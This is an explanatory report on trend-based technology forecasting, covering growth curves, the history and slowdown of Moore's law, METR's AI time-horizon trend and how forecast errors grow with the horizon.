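# Trend-based forecasts of technology: Moore's law, population projections and the singularity argument

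## What a trend extrapolation is made of

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve into the future. Engineers apply it to the price and performance of machines, demographers to the size of populations, and economists to output. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists trend extrapolation as one of four ways to forecast technology, along with expert judgement, models and scenarios. It traces the organised study of technology forecasting to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its military.

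A trend extrapolation needs only a record of the past and a rule for continuing it. A forecaster can extrapolate the price of solar panels without knowing how they are made. But the method assumes, as the committee stated openly, that the future is a logical extension of the past.

### The five parts

A complete trend forecast has five parts: a data series, a curve, a driver that the forecaster assumes will persist, an error margin, and a step from the forecast number to an event people care about. A recent forecast by METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, shows all five. METR measures the capability of AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months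 and expected that, if the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

The data series is the run of past values, and somebody has to choose what to measure and where to start. Moore's law rests on a count of physical objects, but the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each value in METR's series is a statistical estimate, which depends on 228 software tasks and on how long those tasks take people. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timing and relied on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and take up the same space on METR's chart.

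The choice of starting point also matters. METR's date of 2030 came from a series that began in 2019. A reanalysis posted online in 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, left out the oldest models, included newer ones, and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The same type of curve then reached the one-month horizon around September 2028.

The curve is the rule for continuing the series. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that had checked an extrapolation against data left out of the fitting. Those studies used straight lines, exponentials, several kinds of S-curve and a range of statistical time-series methods, and the type that forecast best varied by technology. Tsai and colleagues say that success depends on choosing a suitable curve, but the forecaster has to choose it before the outcome is known.

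The driver of a trend is the process that produces it. The National Research Council's committee warned that extrapolation becomes less reliable if the driver changes substantially, as happened with human population. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that the number of people grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. Had that growth continued unchanged, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today, a fortieth of the real number. Growth instead sped up, most sharply around 1700, and Yakovenko attributes that change to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. Nobody could have predicted this from the population figures up to 3000 BCE, however well the curve fitted them.

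The error margin is an estimate of how far off the number may be. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *Introduction*, which opens a discussion of uncertainty in population forecasting, quote the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who thought it unfair to blame demographers for missing the population 20 years ahead but fair to hold them responsible for telling the public how large their error was likely to be. Margins can be very wide. METR put the 50% horizon of one AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope of a long trend is usually better known than any single point on it. METR notes that the slope hardly changes if GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because the series spans several orders of magnitude.

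The last step is to get from the number to an event. People usually care less about the number than about when a machine will do their job or when a city will run out of water. METR's note gives two reasons why this step adds uncertainty. A manager can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because a model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. A forecaster could be right about the 2030 horizon and still be years off about when software engineers' jobs will change.

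### Three growth equations

The exponential, the logistic and the hyperbola recur in the history of trend forecasting. Each curve solves a short equation for the speed of growth. Here N is the quantity, t is time, and dN/dt is the amount N gains per unit of time.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate r:

dN/dt = rN, with the solution N(t) = N₀ · exp(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting value. The amount added each year is proportional to the current value, as with compound interest. The doubling time of N is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r, whatever the starting value. At 5% a year, it is 13.9 years.

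The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a brake:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L)

L is the ceiling, where the curve flattens out, and k is the initial growth rate. While N is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use this step to explain why a logistic curve starts out looking exponential, and they show that early data carry very little information about L. As N rises, the bracket shrinks. When N reaches half of L, the curve is at its inflection point, where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Growth usually slows because it uses up something finite. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of the sheep that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800, which multiplied freely until they began to compete for grass.

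In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the quantity:

dN/dt = N²/C, with the solution N(t) = C / (tₛ − t)

C is a constant. Dividing the first equation by N gives the percentage rate, N/C, so when N doubles the rate doubles too, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as Sornette and Cauwels show with a simplified version in which the rate jumps at each doubling. A population of two grows at 2% a year and needs 34.65 years to reach four. It then grows at 4% and needs 17.3 years to reach eight, then 8.7 years to reach sixteen. The waiting times add up to 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 69.3 years. (In the smooth equation the rate climbs continuously, and the same population reaches infinity in 50 years.) The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity, tₛ in the solution above, is its finite-time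 singularity. No real quantity can follow the curve that far, so a good hyperbolic fit is also evidence that the growth must change before tₛ. In 1960, physicists fitted such a curve to world population and got a singularity in November 2026.

Positive feedback produces hyperbolic growth when it is strong enough to raise the growth rate itself. In the financial bubbles that Sornette and Cauwels study, rising prices attract buyers, whose buying pushes prices up faster.

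### Straight lines on logarithmic paper

Forecasters who suspect exponential growth usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: 10 lies as far from 100 as 100 does from 1,000. Taking the logarithm of the exponential solution shows why:

ln N = ln N₀ + rt

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line with slope r, which can be extended with a ruler. A logistic curve starts out nearly straight and then bends towards the horizontal, while a hyperbola bends upwards ever more steeply. Plotting 1/N against time straightens the hyperbola, because 1/N = (tₛ − t)/C, a line that falls steadily and reaches zero at the singularity. Yakovenko borrowed this method from the physics of phase transitions and knew of no demographer who had used it on population.

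Logarithmic charts make exponential growth easier to extrapolate by eye as well as with a ruler. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with epidemic curves, participants anticipated exponential growth better on a logarithmic scale, at least for growth rates of around 31%, which were typical of the early COVID-19 epidemic. The drawback is that a forecaster can extend a straight line with a ruler even when the trend is about to change.

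### The same 5%, three futures

Suppose that three quantities start at 1 and grow by about 5% in the first year. The first follows the exponential exp(0.05t). The second follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.05t), which has a singularity at year 20. The third follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3 and k = 0.075. Its growth rate is k(1 − x/3), where x is the current value, so it starts at 0.075 × 2/3 = 5%.

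| Year | Logistic (ceiling 3) | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 1.82 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.03 | 2.59 | 20.00 |

After five years, the highest curve is less than 6% above the lowest. After 19 years, the highest is ten times the lowest. The hyperbola is undefined at year 20. By year 100, the exponential has reached 148, while the logistic curve has levelled off just under 3.

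By year 5, the yearly growth rates have diverged to 4.3% for the logistic curve and 6.7% for the hyperbola, while the exponential is still at 5%. An observer needs accurate data to see the difference. If each annual reading is typically off by 2%, the growth rate computed from two neighbouring readings is off by nearly 3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the logistic curve and the hyperbola. Averaging over many years would reduce some of that error, provided the driver doesn't change in the meantime.

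If an exponential and a hyperbola pass through the same first point and the same late point, the hyperbola stays below the exponential between them, so even in hindsight, hyperbolic growth looks slow for most of its course. Sornette and Cauwels show this with the price of Bitcoin before its fall in late 2013. The best-fitting exponential grew by an average of almost 700% a year, which was far too fast for most of the period and too slow for the final weeks.

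Real forecasts have the same problem. The 2026 reanalysis of METR's data tried four curves: an exponential, two that can accelerate beyond it, and one that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Some forecasters tie a time horizon of 125 working years to the full automation of programming. The exponential reached that horizon in July 2032 on average, with a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. One of the accelerating curves reached it in December 2029 on average, well outside that interval. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of even one month. A 95% interval like the exponential's assumes that the chosen curve is right, so it leaves out the chance that the curve is wrong, which was nearly all of the uncertainty in the 5% example.

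### Projection and forecast

Demographers distinguish between a projection, which states what follows if certain assumptions hold, and a forecast, which states what its maker expects to happen. The U.S. Census Bureau describes its projections as possible courses of population change, given assumptions about births, deaths and migration. *Population projections*, a page by the French policy-research institute IPP, defines a projection as a conditional, "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". In this sense, a projection can be wrong only if its arithmetic is wrong.

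In the *Introduction* to a book on population forecasting, Ahlburg and Lutz (1999) rejected the distinction between projections and forecasts. They argued that demographers could compute any number of projections but publish only one or a few, and that the only sensible reason to choose those is that they seem most likely. They made a similar argument about the "high" and "low" variants often published alongside the middle projection. Official notes warn that these variants are not confidence limits, but readers treat them as such, and Ahlburg and Lutz asked why else anyone would publish them.

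Their argument is strong when an office publishes one central projection and ministries use it to plan schools and pensions. It is weaker for projections made to prevent the outcome or to show that a trend leads somewhere absurd. The projection in which population becomes infinite is at least partly of that sort. In technology forecasting, the two kinds are easy to confuse. A forecast that holds "if the trend continues" depends on whatever drives the trend, but it leaves out how likely that driver is to persist. A reader with a decision to make also needs that probability, which a date on a chart doesn't include.

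The rest of this report examines these parts in three cases: computing hardware, world population, and the argument that machine intelligence will improve itself at an accelerating rate. Hardware comes first because Moore's law has a long data series and an identifiable driver. The report then covers the error margin, including how quickly errors grow as trend forecasts reach further ahead, and the curve, including the hidden ceiling of the S-curve. The discussion of population covers the hyperbola of 1960 and the rival method of counting births and deaths. The argument about machine intelligence comes last because it depends on all five parts and takes the longest step from number to event. Forecasters have derived dates for human-level machines from computing power and economic history, and most recently from the measured abilities of AI models.

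## Moore's law: how the trend was drawn, what sustained it and where it slowed

In April 1965, the magazine *Electronics* published an article by Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor. The article was about the integrated circuit, or chip, a single piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, such as transistors (which act as switches) and resistors. Moore expected the number of components on a chip to double every year for at least ten years. He had very little data, but he defined precisely what he was counting and explained why he thought the growth could continue.

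### A line through five points

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, tracked the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. A simple chip costs nearly as much to make and package as a slightly more complex one, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. But complex chips fail more often in manufacture, and beyond a certain point the extra rejects outweigh the saving. The lowest-cost number was 50 in 1965. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002), a critical history, puts it at about 10 in 1962.

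From his cost curves, Moore estimated that the cheapest chips of 1970 would have about 1,000 components. For 1975 he used a different chart. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. The first point was a single transistor, and the line showed the number of components doubling every year. Sixteen doublings from 1959 to 1975 give 65,536 components, which matches Moore's forecast of 65,000.

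The two charts don't quite match. The line gives about 2,000 components for 1970, twice as many as the cost curves. Growth from 10 components to 50 in three years is one doubling every 15 or 16 months, which is also slower than the line. Moore used the faster rate. He admitted that the longer-term rate was "a bit more uncertain", but he still forecast about twice as far ahead as his data reached back.

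Moore also checked the trend line against what engineers could already do. They could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in a quarter of a square inch. Silicon wafers were already an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental limit on the share of chips that worked, and thought raising it would take only engineering effort. He also thought the heat from so many components would be manageable, because a chip is flat, so every component sits near a surface that can be cooled, and because smaller components can run faster for the same power per unit of area. That second effect was most of what drove Moore's law for the next 40 years.

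### The revision of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), a conference talk given after he co-founded Intel, Moore split the increase in components per chip since 1959 into factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger (4.3 doublings), and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely (5 doublings). Together these gave a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling meant an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100, or nearly 7 doublings, to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant layouts that wasted less silicon on isolating and connecting the components.

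Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other factors, but Moore thought it was running out. The newest chip in his data was a charge-coupled device, a type of memory that wastes very little space because it needs no electrical contacts inside its array. He estimated that better packing could add a factor of four at most. The other two factors alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast that by the end of the decade the pace would fall to about one doubling every two years, the version of the law that people usually quote today.

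In 1975, Moore extrapolated each factor separately and looked for reasons each might stop, whereas in 1965 he had extended a single line. He expected chips with several million components within ten years. By the mid-1980s, Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip, which had about two million components, counting one transistor and one capacitor per bit. The cleverness factor may also have lasted longer than he expected, since Mollick (2006) counts as a later part of it computer-aided design, which helped engineers lay out increasingly complex chips.

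The accuracy of the 1965 forecast depends on which chip it is compared with. The charge-coupled device stored 16,384 bits. Tuomi points out that Moore's chart shows it at around 32,000 components, but that Moore counted it as about 65,000 in his arithmetic. Intel's more conventional 16-kilobit memory of the same year had about 33,000 components, counting one transistor and one capacitor per bit. Compared with that chip, the forecast was too high by a factor of two, or about a year early given annual doubling. That is a small error for an extrapolation from five points. Compared with Intel's 8080 processor, which had 4,500 transistors, the forecast was too high by a factor of 14.

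None of these comparisons tests Moore's forecast, which was for the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on the market, and he did so again in his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995) when he assessed his predictions. Tuomi doubts that the charge-coupled device was ever the cheapest way to buy components, because Intel stopped making it within months.

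### Components, transistors, speed, dollars

The meaning of the law kept changing. According to Tuomi, people in the 1980s began to describe it as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. In the 1990s it became a doubling of processor power every 18 months, and then a doubling of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Moore denied giving the 18-month figure, saying, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He believed that a colleague at Intel had combined the two-year doubling with the rise in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Tuomi objects that people were already using the figure in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising only slowly.

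The choice of doubling time matters a lot over long periods. In ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold, one that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold, and one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid" in any version. He projected transistor counts from Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, to the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million transistors. The most popular version of the law, doubling every 18 months, overshoots that count by about 1.4 billion. Doubling every two years overshoots by only about 10 million, or a quarter of the true figure, after 29 years.

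His objection to the two-year version is that growth within those 29 years was very uneven. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, but only every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. They then jumped when Intel began to put large amounts of memory on the same chip as the processor. One Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a version released a few months later had 19 million, mostly because of added memory. Transistor counts therefore combine processor and memory circuits, in proportions that changed over time.

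This is a good argument against using the law to forecast the next five years, but a weaker one against the long-run average, which held after Tuomi wrote. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* gives over 5 billion transistors for an Intel Xeon processor of 2014. A forecast that started from the Pentium 4 in 2000 and assumed a doubling every two years would have been 5.4 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the law, because the Xeon line is for servers and the Pentium 4 was for ordinary desktop computers.

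Tuomi also tested the version about prices. Because a new computer does more than an old one, economists estimate what buyers pay for extra speed or memory and remove that from the price change. One such series for desktop computers fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts the last figure into a halving time of 24 months and concludes that the 18-month claim fails. But a price that falls by 41% a year is at 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about 16 months. By that arithmetic, the 18-month version was much too fast for the 1970s and 1980s, and slightly too slow for the late 1990s. The claim still can't count as established, because another estimate put the fall between 1995 and 2000 at only 17% a year, or a halving every 45 months. (The next section deals with how wide the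 error margins on such cost forecasts should be.)

AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power* reports that performance on standard test programs grew 58% a year from 1985 to 1996 and 41% a year from 1996 to 2004. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports faster growth for the second period, a 28-fold rise in eight years, followed by a 4.6-fold rise in the eight years after January 2004. Its figures are approximate because the trend line was drawn by eye.

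| Measure | Period | Months to double (or to halve, for prices) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | First decade, from 1971 | 22 | Tuomi |
| | 80386 and 80486 processors | 33 | Tuomi |
| | Pentium to Pentium II | 54 | Tuomi |
| | 1971 to 2014, end to end | about 24 | Calculated from the counts above |
| Quality-adjusted price of desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 42 | Recalculated from Tuomi's rates |
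| | 1989–1994 | 20 | Recalculated from Tuomi's rates |
| | 1994–1999 | 16 | Recalculated from Tuomi's rates |
| Processor performance on test programs | 1985–1996 | 18 | AnandTech |
| | 1996–2004 | 20 to 24 | AnandTech; *A Look Back* |
| | 2004–2012 | 44 | *A Look Back* |

The 18-month version of Moore's law held for processor performance for about 11 years, and the two-year version held for transistor counts for more than four decades, though with long slow stretches. Tuomi is right that no single law fits all the rows, and a forecaster who didn't say which row he was extending could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten within 20 years.

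### What shrinking a transistor does

For about three decades, density, speed and cost all improved together because they had a common cause. In 1974, the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion, which is known as Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the steps.

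Suppose engineers reduce every length on a chip, and its voltage, by a factor of 1.4, which was typical of one generation of chips. Each transistor then takes up about half the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many for roughly the same cost, and the cost per transistor halves. Each transistor also switches 1.4 times faster, so the clock speed can rise by 40%.

The energy needed for each switch falls even more. It is proportional to the capacitance (roughly, how much charge the circuit stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls 1.4 times because the wires are shorter, and the square of the voltage falls 1.4² times, so the energy falls 1.4³ or about 2.7 times. The power that each unit of area consumes is then:

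(transistors per unit area) × (energy per switch) × (switches per second) = 1.96 × 0.364 × 1.4 = 1

Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area and ran 40% faster without getting hotter. While this lasted, people could be loose about what Moore's law measured, and a forecaster could use it to predict speed or price instead of transistor counts without being badly wrong.

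Even in its best years the rule held only roughly. The voltage stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s because engineers wanted new chips to work in existing systems. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimated that power per unit of area had risen 30-fold over about two decades. Power rose mainly because designers doubled the clock speed with every generation, while scaling alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4. Lower voltages could no longer offset the extra power.

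### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its input exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold a small current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How fast it grows depends on the thermal voltage, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature regardless of the transistor's size. Engineers could therefore lower the threshold only so far before idle chips wasted too much power. When the threshold could not fall further, lowering the supply voltage made transistors slower. Horowitz and colleagues found that from the 130-nanometre generation onwards, the supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all.

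If the lengths shrink by a factor of 1.4 but the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and at the same clock speed they use 1.4 times as much power as before. If the clock speed also rises by 40%, they use twice as much as before. After a few such generations, no affordable fan could cool the chip.

Raising the clock speed of an existing design takes even more power. *The Revolution Inside the Box* gives the rule that power rises with the cube of frequency, while the cost of packaging and cooling limits how much power a desktop processor can use.

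In 2002, some forecasters expected 30-gigahertz processors by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. The Pentium 4 of early 2004 ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described clock speeds as stalled, with a 4.7-gigahertz chip as a possible exception. Its committee found that chip power had levelled off and that manufacturers had responded by putting several slower processors on each chip. A program that can run on only one processor at a time benefits little from the others, which is why the last row of the table shows a slowdown.

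The 30-gigahertz forecast failed because the scaling that had raised clock speeds stopped. Dennard had already noted in 1974 that not all the voltages could keep shrinking. The clock-speed data up to 2002 showed no sign of this limit, but an engineer who understood the voltage problem could have predicted that the trend would end, though not exactly when.

### A forecast that became a target

The forecast itself may have helped Moore's law persist. The Economist notes that it isn't a law in Newton's sense and that Intel and the rest of the industry turned it into a self-fulfilling prophecy. A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many suppliers, all ready at about the same time. In 1993, members of the US Semiconductor Industry Association drew up the first industry roadmap, a shared schedule of what the next generations would require. Suppliers who believed the schedule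 had a reason to meet it, because if they didn't, a competitor would.

Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry. He attributes the industry's pace to new uses for chips, which came largely from outside the chip industry. Around 1970, manufacturers couldn't find products complex enough to fill the chips they could make, and calculators and memory chips solved that problem. The personal computer did the same in the 1980s, and the Internet in the 1990s. He also points out that the 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years.

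In the mid-1980s, Intel had the technology to make a one-megabit memory chip, but it would have had to spend $400 million on new facilities, and nobody in the memory business was making money. Intel left the business. The industry as a whole could still follow the trend because other firms did invest, but the forecast alone didn't oblige any company to spend the money.

The roadmap most plausibly coordinated firms that already had reasons to keep shrinking chips, which probably made the trend smoother than it would otherwise have been. This also makes the trend's long life weaker evidence for extrapolation elsewhere, because most trends don't have an industry working to sustain them. The roadmap couldn't remove physical limits, and clock speeds never reached the 30 gigahertz that some people expected.

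### What it cost to keep the pace

A constant doubling time can hide a rapidly growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that effort with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a constant number of researchers should produce a constant growth rate. Bloom and colleagues used a growth rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling of transistors every two years with continuous compounding. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. That number was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. As the growth rate hadn't changed, research productivity must have fallen by a factor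 of 18, or by 6.8% a year.

Each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. By the same estimate, a research force of the 1971 size would have increased transistor density by only about 2% a year in 2014, a rate that doubles density every 36 years.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues included only the part of each firm's research that its patents suggested was about semiconductors, the factor fell to 8. A broader measure gave 26, and Intel alone gave 347. The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry, since Intel was three years old in 1971 and made up 0.4% of the estimated total. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some research by early firms, which would make the rise look too steep. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 keeps the 18-fold figure.

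A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that doubling chip density has become "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The comment argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so it's not surprising that it takes more people. It adds that exponential growth is easy to write down but isn't necessarily the natural thing to expect.

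The objection to the paper's title is fair, and it may be right about how to describe progress. It also strengthens the lesson for forecasting. If exponential growth isn't the natural outcome, it needs funding, so a forecast of the trend is also a forecast that firms will keep increasing their research budgets. They could do so for 40 years because sales grew too. The cost of factories was also rising, and had reached $2 billion for a new Intel plant by 2002.

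### After the roadmap ended

In 2016, HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* relayed a report in *Nature* that the industry would acknowledge for the first time, in its next roadmap, that Moore's law was nearing its end. MIT Technology Review reported the roadmap's forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical.

Transistor density kept growing after 2021, but the gains became smaller. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began producing a denser "3-nanometre" generation in late 2022, although such labels no longer correspond to any particular length on the chip. According to Nvidia's published specifications, its A100 AI chip of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of silicon, and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. Density therefore rose 1.5-fold in two years, less than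 the doubling expected under Moore's law.

Nvidia announced its next design, Blackwell, in 2024, and it was the company's main AI product in 2025. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, which is ahead of Moore's law. But it consists of two pieces of silicon side by side in one package, each with 104 billion transistors, only 1.3 times as many as the H100. Moore had anticipated this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions that are "separately packaged and interconnected".

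The H100 and Blackwell are made with versions of the same manufacturing process, so a piece of silicon of similar size probably costs about the same to make for either. If so, the cost per transistor fell by only about a quarter in two years, and Blackwell's second piece of silicon roughly doubled the silicon cost. Moore's law has therefore held up much worse in its original form, which was about the cheapest way to make components, than in the version that counts transistors per product.

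The record for performance per dollar is harder to establish because Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these chips. Part of the improvement has come from using shorter numbers. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Blackwell introduced a 4-bit format. Each halving of the length lets a chip do roughly twice as many calculations per second with some loss of precision, which AI models tolerate well. But only two more halvings are possible, since the second would leave a single bit per number.

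Defenders of the law say the slowdown in shrinking doesn't matter, because new designs took over and computing kept improving. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a broader version of this argument with a series that goes back to mechanical calculators, which a later section examines.) There is a lot of truth in this. Horowitz and colleagues thought that reformulating a problem, or building specialised hardware for it, could cut the power it needs by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. They also pointed out that two units at half speed use less power than one at full speed. Both approaches suit the training of AI models, which consists largely of doing the same arithmetic on huge numbers of values at once.

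But these gains depend on the task, as Horowitz and colleagues also noted. Dennard scaling sped up every program without anyone rewriting it, whereas programs whose steps must run one after another sped up by 21% a year from 2004 to 2012. Design gains also tend to run out, as Moore expected of the cleverness behind nearly 7 of the 16 doublings by 1975, though engineers may well find more. Extending the performance trend of AI chips into the 2030s assumes that they will and that buyers will pay for ever more silicon, and no rule like Dennard's supports either assumption.

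## How forecast errors grow with distance, and how trend forecasts have scored

Moore's forecast for 1975 was too high by about a factor of two, judged against Intel's 16-kilobit memory of that year. Whether it was a good forecast depends on how large an error to expect ten years ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the expected error in extrapolating a technology's cost and tested it on thousands of forecasts that someone could have made in the past.

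### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Farmer and Lafond treat Moore's law as a claim about cost. They assume that y, the logarithm of a technology's cost, changes by roughly the same amount every year. That amount is the drift, µ. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

Real costs wander around any such line, and the forecast error depends on how they wander. The usual method is a regression on time:

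y(t) = y₀ + µt + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random departure from the line in year t, unrelated to the departures in other years. If a shortage pushes the price 20% above the line this year, the regression model's forecast for next year is still on the line. If the slope is known exactly, the model also implies that a forecast for 20 years ahead is as certain as one for next year, which is hard to believe.

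The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + µ + n(t)

In this model, each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost and changes by the drift plus a random shock n(t). After the same shortage, the price stays 20% higher than it would have been until other shocks cancel the difference. Because the shocks add up, forecasts become less certain with each year ahead. A forecast from this model also starts from the latest actual cost, whereas a regression forecast starts from the fitted line, which the cost may have left years ago.

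Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. Most of their cost series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to choose between the two models with standard statistical tests, so they rely mainly on how well the random walk forecasts.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose a forecaster knows the last m yearly changes in cost and wants to forecast τ years ahead. The natural estimate of the drift, or underlying yearly change, is the average of the m changes. The intermediate values cancel out, so this average is the latest value minus the earliest, divided by m. If the record starts in an unusually expensive year, the estimated fall in cost will therefore be faster.

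Call the estimated drift µ̂. The forecast is y(t) + µ̂τ. The actual outcome is y(t) + µτ plus the τ shocks that haven't happened yet. Subtracting one from the other gives:

error = τ(µ − µ̂) + (sum of τ future shocks)

Let K be the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of a single year's shock. Independent shocks add their variances, so the future shocks contribute τK². The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying that average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the misjudged drift contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, which means the two contributions also add:

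variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Dividing by K² removes the differences in volatility, so that one can pool the errors for transistors with the errors for milk. There is a complication, because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few data points. Sometimes the estimate comes out far too low, and an ordinary error then looks enormous relative to it. This raises the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, to:

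(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With five yearly changes the extra factor is 2, and with 16 it is only 1.15.

The term τ represents future chance variation, and τ²/m represents error in the estimated slope. They are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At shorter horizons, chance matters more, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the distance. At longer horizons, the slope error matters more, and when the horizon is much longer than the record, the typical error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

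### Ten years of transistor costs

The transistor series in Farmer and Lafond's data covers 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over ten years, the natural logarithm of the cost should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the central forecast is that the cost will fall by a factor of about 148.

If the forecaster has only five yearly changes, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The standard error is 0.24 × √30 = 1.31 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3.7 either way, so one standard error covers falls of 40-fold to 550-fold. The 95% range covers falls of 4-fold to 5,700-fold. It extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual 1.96, because the forecaster estimates the volatility from only five numbers.

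The table shows how the uncertainty grows with the horizon and how much a longer record helps. It treats the volatility as known.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | One standard error, using 5 yearly changes | One standard error, using 37 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 3.7 | factor of 2.4 |
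| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 11 | factor of 3.8 |

The longer record makes almost no difference to a forecast one year ahead, but it cuts the error of a 20-year forecast from a factor of 11 to a factor of 3.8.

Moore was in nearly the same position as the five-change forecaster, since he had five data points and forecast ten years ahead. He missed by a factor of two, well within one standard error of 3.7, though the comparison is loose because he was forecasting the number of components and not their cost. An error of 3.7 is also smaller than it sounds when measured in time. If costs fall by a factor of e^0.5 every year, it equals about two and a half years of progress.

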